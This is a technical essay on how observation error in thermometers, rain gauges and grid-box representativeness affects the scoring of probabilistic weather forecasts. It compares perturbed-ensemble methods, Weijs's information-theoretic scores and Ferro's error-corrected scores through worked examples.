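The complaint is fair if it is about the size of the score. A forecaster who knows the temperature exactly scores 0.56 instead of 0, and he would score better with the same forecasts if someone installed a more accurate thermometer. But that doesn't make the two methods equally bad. With the perturbed ensemble, a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting reality as well as possible and leaving the verifier to add the error, whereas with the observational-probability method he has to exaggerate his uncertainty about reality.

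The perturbed-ensemble method has a different weakness. It doesn't penalise justified precision, but when the observations are poor it barely penalises unjustified precision either. This supports part of Renooij's argument about what uncertain observations can verify. Suppose a forecaster should report a standard deviation of 0.5 but reports zero, claiming to know the temperature exactly. Scored against the truth, his expected CRPS rises from 0.282 to 0.399. Under the perturbed-ensemble method it rises only from 0.631 to 0.633, and the verifier would need more than 800 independent forecasts for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

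Adding the observation error to the forecast can also rank two imperfect forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose a rival with the same information is too cautious and reports a standard deviation of 1. Against the truth he scores 0.328, better than the overconfident forecaster's 0.399. After the verifier adds the observation error to both forecasts, the cautious rival scores 0.641 and the overconfident forecaster 0.633, so the order reverses. Ferro, who considers the existing approaches unsatisfactory, designed his correction to avoid errors of this kind.

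These calculations also assume that the verifier knows the size of the observation error. If the true standard error is 1 and he assumes 1.1, the best-scoring forecast has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.5. If he assumes 0.9, the best-scoring forecast has a standard deviation of 0.66. Overstating the thermometer's error by 10% is enough to make a badly overconfident forecast look ideal, because the observation error is so much larger than the forecast error.

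Talagrand and colleagues, drawing on work by Neill Bowler, also suggested removing the error from the distribution of observations. If the observation errors are independent of the true values, the observations that follow a given forecast have the true distribution blurred by the error. A verifier who knows the error distribution can in principle reverse the blurring. Talagrand and colleagues describe doing this with Fourier transforms, which turn the blurring into a multiplication that division can undo. For normal distributions, the verifier only has to subtract the error variance from the variance of the observations. If the observations vary around the forecasts with variance 1.25 and the error variance is 1, the true values vary around the forecasts with variance 0.25.

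They doubted, with good reason, that verifiers would have enough data for this. In the normal example, 100 independent forecasts would give an estimate of 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.18. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate would take about 5,000 forecasts. An observing system that can detect poor forecasts may therefore provide little evidence of whether good ones have the right spread.

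### Rain gauges and grid boxes

For many weather forecasts, the difference in scale between forecast and observation is a bigger problem than faulty instruments. A global model gives an average for a grid box that may be tens of kilometres across, while a rain gauge measures the rain at one spot. The gauge can be perfectly accurate and still a poor guide to the average. Meteorologists call this mismatch *representativeness error*.

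In *Observational probability method to assess ensemble precipitation forecasts*, Santos and Ghelli (2011) scored ensembles from ECMWF and the Spanish Meteorological Agency against the distribution of rainfall measurements within each grid box. As in Candille and Talagrand's comparison, resolution improved and reliability became much worse. The loss of reliability was greatest for low rainfall thresholds, and larger where the distribution of rain within the box was more asymmetric. The overall Brier skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast, rose except at low thresholds.

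The method changed only the observations, so it is doubtful that the improved resolution is a sign of better skill, as Santos and Ghelli treat it. Whether the lower reliability is a real fault depends on what the forecasters were trying to predict. If a forecast gives the chance of rain at a randomly chosen place in the box, the share of the box where it rains is the right comparison, and an ensemble that is too narrow deserves the penalty. The comparison is unfair if the forecast is of the average over the box. A hundred gauges might measure that average very accurately even though their readings differed widely, and a forecaster who predicted it precisely would be penalised because showers are patchy.

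In *On the impact of observation uncertainty on ensemble verification results* (2018), Zied Ben Bouallègue, a researcher at ECMWF, instead perturbs the ensemble, as Saetra and colleagues did. He argues that the quality of the observations shouldn't affect the ranking of competing forecasting systems. In *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Forecasts* (2020), he gives the same warning as Ferro about ignoring the error.

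His way of estimating the error partly addresses the concern that too large an estimate could make a bad ensemble look good. He uses a dense network of European weather stations to compare measurements at single places with averages over the surrounding area, and from these pairs he estimates the distribution of a point measurement for a given area average. He doesn't use the forecasts in the estimate, so he can't adjust it to suit them. He fits a normal distribution for temperature, a normal distribution cut off at zero for wind speed, and, for rainfall, a skewed distribution with a separate allowance for dry days. Ben Bouallegue, Haiden and colleagues (2020) deal with rainfall in more detail in *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts*.

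In tests on European temperature forecasts for the summer of 2018, adding the error to the ensemble reduced the measured forecast error. It also made the probabilities of temperatures above 25 degrees more reliable in forecasts five days ahead. Ben Bouallegue points out that adding the error amounts to improving the forecast, because it turns a prediction for a grid box into one for a particular place. The better scores therefore apply only to the perturbed ensemble, and show that it is reliable for weather stations. A user who takes the raw ensemble as a forecast for his own garden will still find it too narrow.

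How much observation uncertainty matters depends on the measure. Pappenberger (2009), in *The skill of probabilistic precipitation forecasts under observational uncertainties*, studied forecasts of average rainfall over river catchments for 43 days in the summer of 2002. Allowing for uncertainty in the observations clearly changed the rank histograms and the relative entropy, a measure of the difference between two distributions, but had little effect on the Brier skill score. The period was short, but the result fits Saetra and colleagues' finding that rank histograms are unusually sensitive to observation error.

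### Current practice

In 2026, researchers still commonly score AI weather models against a single reference dataset as if it were the truth. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes an AI ensemble of 49 runs. Its main scores compare the forecasts with ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather by combining old measurements with a modern model. The paper also scores forecasts against weather station observations. Its version of the CRPS corrects for the limited number of runs in an ensemble, but not for errors in the observations.

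Seasonal forecasters can estimate observational error more directly with an ensemble reanalysis, which supplies several versions of past weather instead of one. *Uncertainties in the observational reference* notes that studies increasingly find appreciable errors in reanalyses, especially for rainfall and wind speed. It considers both ensemble reanalyses and scores that allow for this uncertainty. Even with an estimate of the error, the verifier still has to decide whether to add it to the forecast or to the observation.

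*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* describes scoring against ECMWF's operational analysis as standard practice for AI models. It reports that 39–45% of record temperatures in 2022 were above every run in ECMWF's conventional ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2, one of the two AI models tested. Saetra and colleagues' work gives reason for caution about such counts, because errors in the analysis can put values outside a good ensemble. This is more likely when only records in the analysis are counted, because those are occasions when the analysis is more often too warm.

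Such errors probably don't explain the large gap between the models, since all were scored against the same analysis. Weather station measurements also confirmed the paper's overall results, and the paper includes Ferro's error-corrected scores as a further check. But scoring against an analysis can still favour models that have learned its systematic errors, because they will predict the analysis better than they predict the weather. AI models are trained on analyses and reanalyses, and the paper suggests that they may have inherited a day–night pattern in their errors from this training.

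All the forecasts in the paper also start from ECMWF analyses. Saetra and colleagues found that this distorts the results at the shortest range. At the start of a forecast, the analysis lies in the middle of the ensemble by construction, so it can never be an outlier, however wrong it is. Adding random noise to the runs doesn't solve this, because that method assumes that observation errors are independent of forecast errors.

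## Dutch rainfall forecasts: distance from the observation or from the truth

Hydrologists face the same problem when they check forecasts of rain and river flow. In *Accounting for Observational Uncertainty in Forecast Verification*, Weijs and Van De Giesen (2011) replaced the reading with a probability distribution for the truth, as in the observational-probability method. They proposed two scores, which use logarithms where Renooij had used squared errors. The divergence score measures how far a forecast is from the uncertain observation, and the cross-entropy score estimates how far it is from the truth. Weijs's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Information Theory for Risk-based Water System Operation* (2011), covers the same work at greater length.

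A score that measured distance from the truth wouldn't penalise a forecaster for knowing more than the verifier. But the difference between these two scores doesn't depend on the forecast, so they penalise extra precision by the same amount. For very confident forecasts, that penalty is much larger than Renooij's.

### Surprise, measured in bits

Both scores come from information theory, the mathematical study of how messages reduce uncertainty. Its basic quantity is surprise, another name for the logarithmic score, which is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Heads on a fair coin gives one bit of surprise, and a flood with a one-in-a-thousand chance gives about ten.

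*Entropy* is the surprise a person expects, given his own probabilities. If the verifying distribution gives each outcome $i$ probability $o_i$, its entropy is

$$H(o) = -\sum_i o_i \log_2 o_i$$

A verifier who is sure what happened has an entropy of zero. One who is 90% sure that the event happened has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and one who has no idea whether it happened has an entropy of one bit.

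The *divergence score* for a forecast $f$ is the extra surprise that someone with the forecast should expect compared with someone who has the verifying distribution, assuming that the verifying distribution is right:

$$DS = \sum_i o_i \log_2 \frac{o_i}{f_i}$$

The *cross-entropy score* is the forecast's whole expected surprise at the truth, again using the verifier's probabilities:

$$XES = -\sum_i o_i \log_2 f_i$$

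Lower is better for both. Expanding the logarithm in the first formula gives

$$XES = DS + H(o)$$

The two scores differ by the verifier's remaining uncertainty, which over a series of forecasts is the average of $H(o)$, the entropy of the verifying distribution. $H(o)$ doesn't depend on the forecast $f$, so two forecasters judged on the same observations are the same number of bits apart under either score. The divergence score reaches its minimum of zero only when the forecast equals the verifying distribution, so both scores are best there.

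Suppose the verifier gives the event a probability of 0.9 after seeing the reading. The table shows how different forecasts score, and then the logarithmic scores they would get if someone found out the truth.

| Forecast probability | Divergence score | Cross-entropy score | True loss if the event happened | True loss if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.81 | 0.044 | 0.513 | 0.304 | 2.396 |
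| 0.9 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.152 | 3.322 |
| 0.99 | 0.208 | 0.677 | 0.014 | 6.644 |
| 0.999 | 0.529 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 9.966 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0 | infinite |

If the event happened, the forecast of 0.99 lost only 0.014 bits, less than a tenth of what the forecast of 0.9 lost. But both new scores rank it below the forecast of 0.9, and they rate a forecast of 0.999 hardly better than a coin toss.

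Renooij's score gives 0.81 and 0.99 the same penalty, but the divergence score penalises 0.99 nearly five times as heavily as 0.81.

### Which score should verifiers use?

When Weijs compares the two scores, he is mainly concerned with places that have measurements of different quality. Worse observations lead to better divergence scores, which could mislead anyone comparing forecasts for two towns with similar climates. His comparison doesn't discuss forecasts that are sharper than the observation.

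In an invented extreme case, it rains on 90% of days in two towns, and a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain every day in both. One town has a perfect rain gauge. The other's gauge is broken, so the verifier there can only put the chance that it rained at 90% each day. The forecaster's average divergence score is 0.469 bits in the first town and zero, the best possible score, in the second. His average cross-entropy score is 0.469 bits in both towns, which is also his true average loss.

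Weijs concludes that the cross-entropy score allows a better comparison, because the benchmark is the truth in both places. He finds the divergence score philosophically attractive in one respect, because it doesn't refer to a truth beyond the observations. The verifier can also calculate it exactly. Weijs calls it "the exact divergence from an estimate of the truth", whereas the cross-entropy score only estimates the divergence from the truth itself.

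His argument for the cross-entropy score is sound for the two towns, where the forecaster knows no more than the verifier. It has a problem when the forecaster knows more, because the estimate leaves out that extra knowledge.

### Rain at De Bilt

Weijs tried both scores on forecasts by the Dutch meteorological institute, KNMI, for De Bilt. The forecasts gave the probability of at least 0.3 mm of rain in a day and ran from December 2005 to November 2008. KNMI had produced them by feeding ECMWF's single forecast and its ensemble into a statistical model. The average probability of rain was 46%, so someone who knew only that average would have had 0.996 bits of uncertainty each day, almost the maximum of 1 bit for a yes/no event.

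Ordinarily a verifier counts a day as rainy if the gauge shows 0.3 mm or more. Weijs instead assumed that the true amount was normally distributed around the reading, and took the probability of rain to be the part of that distribution above the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, a reading of 0.4 mm gives an 84% probability of rain. With a standard deviation of 0.03 mm, a reading of 0.2 mm gives 0.04%. (The thesis prints 93% and 5% for these two cases. Those figures fit a threshold of 0.25 mm, which may reflect the fact that the readings were rounded to the nearest 0.1 mm.)

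He then increased the assumed standard deviation from zero to 0.3 mm. The divergence score improved, because it falls as the observations become more uncertain, but the cross-entropy score got worse. If the error model was right, a verifier who took the readings as the truth would have overestimated the quality of the forecasts.

Weijs found that most of the deterioration came from days when the gauge showed no rain. For a reading of zero, the normal model gives a 0.1% probability that at least 0.3 mm fell if the standard deviation is 0.1 mm, 7% if it is 0.2 mm, and 16% if it is 0.3 mm. The model also gives a 50% probability that a negative amount of rain fell. Many of these days were cloudless, as Weijs points out, so the zero readings were almost certain to be right.

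On these dry days, the scores can penalise justified confidence. Suppose one forecaster gave a cloudless day a 5% chance of rain and another gave it 20%. If the verifier accepts the zero reading as true, they lose 0.07 and 0.32 bits respectively. If the verifier instead uses the normal model with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm, their cross-entropy scores are 0.75 and 0.64 bits, so the vaguer forecast scores better. The verifier's error model is at fault here, because the forecaster who said 5% was right to be surer than the verifier.

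Weijs changed the model so that zero readings counted as certain. The cross-entropy score then stayed almost constant as the assumed error grew, and sometimes improved slightly. He took this as a sign that his estimate of the forecasts' quality was robust to normal errors of up to 0.3 mm, provided the zero readings were reliable.

The verifier's change was sensible, but it relied on knowing that many of those days had no clouds, which the gauge reading doesn't show. A forecaster can also have information that the gauge reading lacks. The absence of clouds was obvious enough for the verifier to notice and correct his model. When only the forecaster has the extra information, the verifier has no reason to make the correction, so the penalty remains.

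The Dutch data can't show which estimate was closest to the truth, because nobody had an independent record of how much rain actually fell. Weijs says the exercise was only meant to illustrate the method, and that researchers need further experiments to find realistic error models. He also acknowledges that nobody can verify an error model directly when the true value can't be observed. The journal article concludes more generally that ignoring observation error can make forecasts look better or worse than they are, depending on the type of error.

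### When the forecaster is always right

The instrument that is right 90% of the time allows a cleaner test, because we know the truth by construction. All figures in the next table are long-run averages in bits. The fifth forecaster's mistakes are independent of the instrument's.

| Forecaster | Logarithmic score against the truth | Logarithmic score against the reading | Cross-entropy score | Divergence score |
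|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always knows, gives the true outcome 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Always knows, gives the true outcome 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.677 | 1.208 | 0.739 |
| Always knows, gives the true outcome 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.469 | 0.723 | 0.254 |
| Always knows, gives the true outcome 0.82 | 0.286 | 0.505 | 0.680 | 0.211 |
| Gives one outcome 0.99 every time, is right nine times in ten | 0.677 | 1.208 | 1.632 | 1.163 |
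| Always says 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.531 |

The cross-entropy score is supposed to estimate the real loss, shown in the first column. It is exactly right for the forecaster who always says 0.5 and knows nothing, but for the one who always gives the true outcome a probability of 0.99, it estimates a loss of 1.208 bits when the real loss is 0.014. It therefore ranks him below the forecaster who knows nothing. In this example, the same happens to any forecaster who always gives the true outcome a probability above about 0.976. Renooij's score at least put every forecaster who knew the truth ahead of the one who knew nothing.

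For the forecaster who gives a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy score is also a worse estimate than the verifier would get by ignoring the instrument's errors. Treating the reading as correct gives him a score of 0.677 bits, which is still far too high but ranks him ahead of the uninformed forecaster.

As under Renooij's score, the forecaster does best by reporting the average probability he expects the verifier to assign to the event. If he knows the event will happen, that average is 0.82. The logarithm changes only how much he loses by reporting his own belief instead.

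Weijs divides each score into what he calls missing, correct and wrong information, which correspond to the uncertainty, resolution and reliability terms of the Brier score. The two scores differ only in the uncertainty term. The forecaster at 0.99 supplies 1 bit of correct information when judged against the truth, and 0.014 bits of wrong information because he is slightly too cautious. When judged with the verifying distribution, he supplies 0.320 bits of correct information and 0.528 bits of wrong information, although his preferred outcome is always the true one.

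The cross-entropy score requires the verifier's probabilities to be reliable estimates of the truth. They are reliable here, since the event happens in 90% of the cases with a "yes" reading. But they must also stay right among the cases where the forecaster said yes, and the estimate fails because the event always happens in those cases.

### A bookmaker who knows less than the gambler

An earlier chapter of the thesis contains a good argument against scoring a forecaster with a less-informed person's probabilities, though Weijs doesn't apply it to these scores. A bookmaker takes bets on a rolled die he can't see. He gives each face a probability of one sixth and offers six times the stake on each. A gambler sees one side of the die and, knowing that opposite faces add up to seven, rules out both that number and the one opposite it. He gives each of the other four numbers a probability of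 one quarter and divides his money equally among them.

Whichever of the four faces comes up, the gambler gets back six times a quarter of his money, a gain of 50%. If he can repeat this thirty times, he turns $1 into more than $190,000. The bookmaker thinks all six faces are equally likely, so he expects the gambler, who has bet nothing on two of them, to lose everything sooner or later. Weijs calculates that the gambler should expect his capital to grow by 0.585 bits per bet, which is the factor of 1.5, while the bookmaker should expect it to shrink without limit. Weijs comments that they can't both be right, and that the gambler will win because he has more information.

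The bookmaker's calculation uses the same formula as the divergence score, with the bookmaker as verifier and the gambler as forecaster. The gambler's score is infinite only because he ruled out two faces that really were impossible.

Weijs adds a second gambler, who can read more from the pattern of dots on the visible side and has narrowed the result down to two numbers. He judges the first gambler's bets to be as good as the first gambler thinks they are. If the second gambler does the scoring, the first gambler gets a cross-entropy of 2 bits and the bookmaker gets 2.585, which ranks them correctly. If the bookmaker uses the same formula, he gives himself 2.585 bits and the first gambler an infinite penalty. The formula works for the second gambler because he knows everything that the people he is judging know. A verifier with a noisy instrument often lacks some of what the forecaster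 knows.

### The unlimited penalty

The logarithmic score's infinite penalty was controversial even for outcomes that everyone can see. Weijs counts it among the score's strengths, saying "you have to be cruel to be kind". He argues that a user who really trusted a forecast of certainty would risk anything on it. Weijs reports that the economist Reinhard Selten made it an axiom that scores should never give infinite penalties, and regarded such "hypersensitivity" as an unacceptable value judgement. Weijs replies by asking readers to imagine the economic consequences of wrongly ruling out improbable events.

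The harm done by being certain and wrong depends on the stakes. Unlike MacKay's bankrupt gambler, a gambler who bets a fixed sum each week can try again after a loss. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, consider forecasts that give a single value with no probabilities. Taken literally, such forecasts assign probability 1 to that value, so a single wrong one makes the divergence score infinite. In practice people judge them much more mildly. A reservoir operator who prepares for an inflow of 200 cubic metres per second is also quite well prepared for 210. Weijs and colleagues suggest that users either read some uncertainty into such forecasts or judge them by how well they support decisions.

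Weijs's defence makes sense when the outcome is known, because then only a forecaster who was wrong can receive the infinite penalty. When the observation is uncertain, a forecaster who says 1 receives it whenever the verifier has any doubt, even one chance in a million, and even if the forecast was right. His average penalty then stays infinite, however well he forecasts later. The argument about reckless users doesn't apply to a forecaster who was right, since anyone who staked everything on his forecast would have won.

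Telling forecasters never to give a probability of 1 wouldn't fix the scores, because the forecaster in the table who stops at 0.99 already scores worse than one who knows nothing. It is still good advice for rain forecasts, and Weijs could offer it in reply, since he argues elsewhere in the thesis against giving anything zero probability. His reason is that a rational person who has done so can't change his mind, whatever he learns later.

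Some verifiers avoid infinite scores by setting a minimum probability. Lawson (2026), *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, proposes scores for forecasts that can express partial ignorance. It counts any probability below 0.01 as 0.01, so the largest possible penalty is 6.64 bits. Lawson calls the choice of limit subjective. In the instrument example, this limit would reduce the certain forecaster's cross-entropy score from infinity to about 1.2 bits, which is still worse than always forecasting 0.5.

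A better solution is to add the error to the forecast, as the perturbed-ensemble method does. Weijs mentions that Bröcker and Smith had proposed a score of this kind. If the verifier does this for the 90% instrument and applies the ordinary logarithmic score to the reading, the certain forecaster averages 0.469 bits, the cautious one who says 0.9 averages 0.505, the one who is 99% sure but wrong one time in ten averages 0.713, and the one who always says 0.5 averages 1, which is the right order. No forecaster can lose more than 3.3 bits on any occasion. The instrument's error rate sets this limit, so the verifier doesn't have to choose one.

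## Ferro's correction for observation error

Adding the instrument's error to a forecast puts the certain and cautious forecasters in the right order, but it scores them on how well they predict the reading. Ferro, a statistician at the University of Exeter, leaves the forecast alone and adjusts the score. His *error-corrected scores* use only the forecast, the observation and the error model, yet on average they equal the scores the forecasts would get if they were checked against the truth. A forecaster who knows more than the verifier therefore has no reason to hide it. However, the verifier has to know the error model, and the scores for single forecasts are very noisy.

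### What was wrong with the existing scores

Ferro's best-known complaint is that ordinary scores can favour the forecaster who predicts the truth less well, as the Brier score against the reading favours the cautious forecaster. He also objects that scores change when the quality of the observations changes, which can hide a real change in the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster always gives one outcome a probability of 1. In the first year he is right every time, and the readings are 80% accurate. In the second he is right 95% of the time, and a new instrument makes the readings 90% accurate. His forecasts have got worse, but his Brier score against the readings improves from 0.20 to 0.14.

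Ferro found the earlier ways of allowing for observation error unsatisfactory on both counts. This is clearly true of scoring against the verifier's probability, which favours the cautious forecaster even more strongly. It is less clear for the perturbed-ensemble method, which adds the error to the forecast. Let $a$ be the false-yes rate, the probability of a "yes" reading when the event doesn't happen, and $b$ the false-no rate, the probability of a "no" reading when it does. For the Brier score, a little algebra shows that the average after adding the error to the forecast is

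$$(1-a-b)^2 \times \text{(Brier score against the truth)} + \text{a constant}$$

With the 90% instrument, the average is 0.64 times the true Brier score plus 0.09, a constant that doesn't depend on the forecast. The average therefore ranks two forecasters correctly if they are judged on the same readings, and a verifier who only wants to compare them on yes/no events can reasonably use this method.

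Adding the observation error to forecasts still doesn't solve the problem of changing instruments, because both the multiplier and the constant depend on the error rates. It also doesn't guarantee that other scores will rank forecasters correctly. A forecaster who gives probability 1 and is wrong once in a thousand forecasts has an infinite logarithmic score against the truth. After the verifier adds the error, his score is finite and better than the cautious forecaster's.

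### Bowler's method

Neill Bowler had already published a method for removing observation error from the counts of hits and false alarms in 2006. *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification* (Bowler, 2007) describes the method and applies it to forecasts that the wind about a mile up would exceed 10 metres per second.

The verifier takes all the occasions with the same forecast and removes the effect of measurement error from the distribution of measured wind speeds, as Talagrand and colleagues later suggested. This step, called deconvolution, gives an estimate of how often the true speed was above 10. Bowler used balloon measurements from November 2006 to January 2007 and assumed normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.6 metres per second. The corrected distributions were slightly narrower than the measured ones.

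For an instrument that only reads "yes" or "no", the same idea needs one line of algebra. If the event follows a certain forecast with frequency $h$, "yes" readings follow it with frequency $g = a + (1-a-b)h$, so

$$h = \frac{g-a}{1-a-b}$$

Suppose that on many occasions a forecaster says an event is certain, and an instrument that is right 90% of the time reads "yes" on 82% of them. The event actually happened on (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 90% of those occasions.

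According to Bowler, adding observation error to the forecast attributes the error to the forecast and reduces the measured resolution, whereas deconvolution attributes it to the observation. He considers the difference unimportant for rank histograms, which don't measure resolution, but important for yes/no events.

### Deriving the correction

Ferro's method gives each forecast its own corrected score, whereas Bowler's corrects frequencies over many occasions. For yes/no events, Ferro's method works with any proper score that stays finite.

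Let $s(f,1)$ be the ordinary score of forecast $f$ if the event happens and $s(f,0)$ its score if it doesn't. The verifier needs two numbers, $c_1$ to use after a "yes" reading and $c_0$ to use after a "no". Their average has to equal the true score whichever outcome is true:

$$(1-b)\,c_1 + b\,c_0 = s(f,1)$$
$$a\,c_1 + (1-a)\,c_0 = s(f,0)$$

Solving this pair of equations gives

$$c_1 = \frac{(1-a)\,s(f,1) - b\,s(f,0)}{1-a-b}, \qquad c_0 = \frac{(1-b)\,s(f,0) - a\,s(f,1)}{1-a-b}$$

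When the event happened, the sum to check is $(1-b)c_1 + bc_0$. Its terms in $s(f,0)$ cancel, and the coefficient of $s(f,1)$ is $[(1-a)(1-b)-ab]/(1-a-b)$, which equals 1.

The next table applies the formulas to the Brier score and the 90% instrument.

| Forecast probability | Corrected score after "yes" | Corrected score after "no" | Average if the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
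| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 1.125 | 0 |

The last column equals the Brier score against the truth. A forecast of 1 scores −0.125 when the reading agrees with it, which is better than the perfect Brier score of 0. This offsets the 1.125 that a correct forecast of 1 scores when the reading is wrong, which happens one time in ten.

The correction keeps the score proper. A forecaster who believes that the event has probability $q$ expects a corrected score of $q\,s(f,1) + (1-q)\,s(f,0)$, the same as if the forecast were scored against the truth, so he does best by reporting $q$. The formulas don't use the verifier's prior, so verifiers who disagree about how common the event is will give the same forecast the same score.

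Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who always gives the true outcome a probability of 0.99 scores 0.014 bits against the truth, but his cross-entropy score is 1.208 bits. His corrected score is −0.81 when the reading agrees with him and 7.47 when it doesn't, and it averages 0.014. However, if he gives a probability of 1, the corrected score is minus infinity when the reading agrees and plus infinity when it doesn't, so it has no average. A verifier who expects claims of certainty should correct the Brier score instead.

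The computer scientists Liu and Chen (2018) reached the same formula in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* by adapting a machine-learning technique for training models on data with some wrong labels. They wanted to reward people for honest probabilities when only an unreliable version of the answer is available. They proved that the corrected score equals, on average, the score against the true answer, and that any strictly proper score remains strictly proper after correction.

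Ferro illustrates his scores with three datasets, including forecasts of tornadoes and of ice forming on aircraft. Tornadoes suit the correction because observers miss some of them. As an invented example, suppose observers miss 40% of tornadoes and report one on 0.1% of the occasions when there is none. If the verifier treats the reports as the truth, a forecaster who thinks a tornado has a 50% chance gets his best expected Brier score by saying 30%. With the corrected score, he should say 50%.

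### Can the verifier check great confidence?

A long enough record of uncertain observations can show whether a forecaster was right to be so sure, which Renooij denied when defending her penalty. Take an instrument that is right 90% of the time and two forecasters who always give one of two outcomes a probability of 1. The first forecaster is always right. The second is right 90% of the time, and his mistakes are independent of the instrument's. The first agrees with the instrument on 90% of occasions. The second agrees with it when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. Their corrected Brier scores average 0 and 0.10, the same as if they were scored against the truth.

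If both forecast the same events, the average difference between them reaches twice its standard error after about 59 cases, compared with 36 if the instrument were perfect.

Distinguishing justified certainty from excessive caution takes more cases. The certain forecaster's corrected score is better than the cautious one's by 0.035 when the instrument is right and worse by 0.215 when it is wrong. The certain forecaster's average advantage is 0.01 per case, with a standard deviation of 0.075, so the expected advantage equals two standard errors after $(2 \times 0.075 / 0.01)^2 = 225$ cases. Even then, the verifier has only about an even chance of seeing a difference that large. The expected advantage reaches three standard errors after about 500 cases.

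The numbers rise quickly as the instrument gets worse:

| Instrument is right | Corrected score for a forecast of 1, reading agrees | Corrected score for a forecast of 1, reading disagrees | Cases to tell always right from right 90% of the time | Cases to tell certain from cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | 1.01 | 38 | 17 |
| 90% | −0.125 | 1.125 | 59 | 225 |
| 80% | −0.33 | 1.33 | 107 | 711 |
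| 70% | −0.75 | 1.75 | 246 | 2,100 |
| 60% | −2 | 3 | 996 | 9,600 |

The instrument's errors cause this difficulty, and the corrected score does not make it worse. For the Brier score, the perturbed-ensemble method shrinks the difference between two forecasters by the same factor on every occasion, so telling them apart takes just as many cases as with the corrected score.

In Renooij's disease example, the forecaster said 99% and the doctors could reach only 90% certainty. Suppose the forecaster always gives 99% to the outcome he favours. A verifier whose test is right 90% of the time needs about 115 cases to tell whether the forecaster is right 99% of the time or only 90%, compared with about 45 if the outcomes were known. Collecting 115 cases is quite practical for a hospital that treats many such patients. But telling 99% from 98% takes about 6,400 cases with the test, compared with 780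 with known outcomes. For anyone with an ordinary amount of data, Renooij's claim is therefore wrong about large differences in confidence and nearly right about very small ones. In either case, it does not justify a penalty that would remain however much data was collected.

### Temperatures and other quantities

For numerical forecasts, Ferro corrects the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the forecast:

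$$D = \ln v + \frac{(x-m)^2}{v}$$

Lower is better. The first term rewards a narrow forecast, and the second penalises an error that is large for the variance the forecaster claimed. If the observation $y$ has an independent error that averages zero and has variance $r^2$, then $(y-m)^2$ is on average $r^2$ larger than $(x-m)^2$. The verifier only has to subtract the excess:

$$D_c = \ln v + \frac{(y-m)^2 - r^2}{v}$$

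For a normal forecast, the logarithmic score is half the Dawid–Sebastiani score plus a constant, so the same subtraction corrects it. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) points out that this correction uses only the size of the error, even when the verifier knows the distribution of the truth.

In the short-range temperature example, the forecaster's information justifies a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The table compares long-run scores for an honest forecaster and two rivals with the same central forecast. On average, the corrected score equals the score against the true temperature.

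| Reported standard deviation | Against the truth, and corrected | Ignoring the error | Adding the error to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | −0.39 | 3.61 | 1.22 |
| 1 (too cautious) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 0.25 (overconfident) | 1.23 | 17.23 | 1.24 |

As with the CRPS, adding the observation error to the forecasts ranks the overconfident forecaster above the cautious one. Only the corrected score ranks all the forecasters correctly. With that score, it takes about 280 independent forecasts for the honest forecaster's lead over the cautious one to reach two standard errors, compared with about 11 if the thermometer were perfect.

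The same reasoning applies to post-processing, in which forecasters statistically adjust an ensemble's output, and Ferro also used his scores for this purpose. Forecasters often choose the adjustment that would have given the best scores in the past. In this example, a corrected score would lead them to the justified variance of 0.25, while a score that ignores observation error would lead them to 1.25.

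The CRPS, which weather centres use more widely, is harder to correct. When the forecast and the error are both normal, an exact correction exists only if the forecast's standard deviation is at least as large as the error's. There is therefore no exact correction for a forecast more precise than the instrument, which is the case that matters here. Averaging a corrected score over the observation error blurs it by at least the width of the error, and the CRPS of a narrower forecast changes too abruptly with the truth to be the result of such averaging.

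### Finding the error rates

All these results assume that the verifier knows how often the instrument is wrong. Bowler says observation errors are difficult to estimate. One method he mentions compares measurements at different places and estimates how much they would still differ if they were taken at the same place. Another uses the differences that appear when a weather centre repeatedly combines observations with its model.

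Sometimes a better instrument is available for part of the record. Pocernich, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, used information from research aircraft as a gold standard for pilots' reports of icing.

If there is no gold standard, several independent sources may be enough. Liu and Chen use the reports of other forecasters. They count how often a report says yes, how often two reports on the same question both say yes, and how often three do. If the reports are independent given the truth, and yes has an overall frequency of $p$, these three frequencies should be

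$$p(1-b)^k + (1-p)\,a^k \qquad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3$$

This gives three equations for the three unknowns $p$, $a$ and $b$. We still have to know whether yes is the more common answer, because reversing every answer and every report would produce the same data. The method also fails if yes and no are equally common. In tests on seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked reports in much the same order as scores based on the real answers. But people who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement then makes them look more accurate than they are.

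If the verifier assumes the wrong error rate, forecasters have a reason to misreport. Suppose the instrument is wrong 10% of the time but the verifier assumes 15%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 then gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 0.96. If the verifier assumes 5%, the best report is 0.86. As with the perturbed-ensemble method, overstating the error rate rewards exaggeration and understating it rewards caution. Scoring more forecasts doesn't help, because it reduces the noise in the average score but not the bias.

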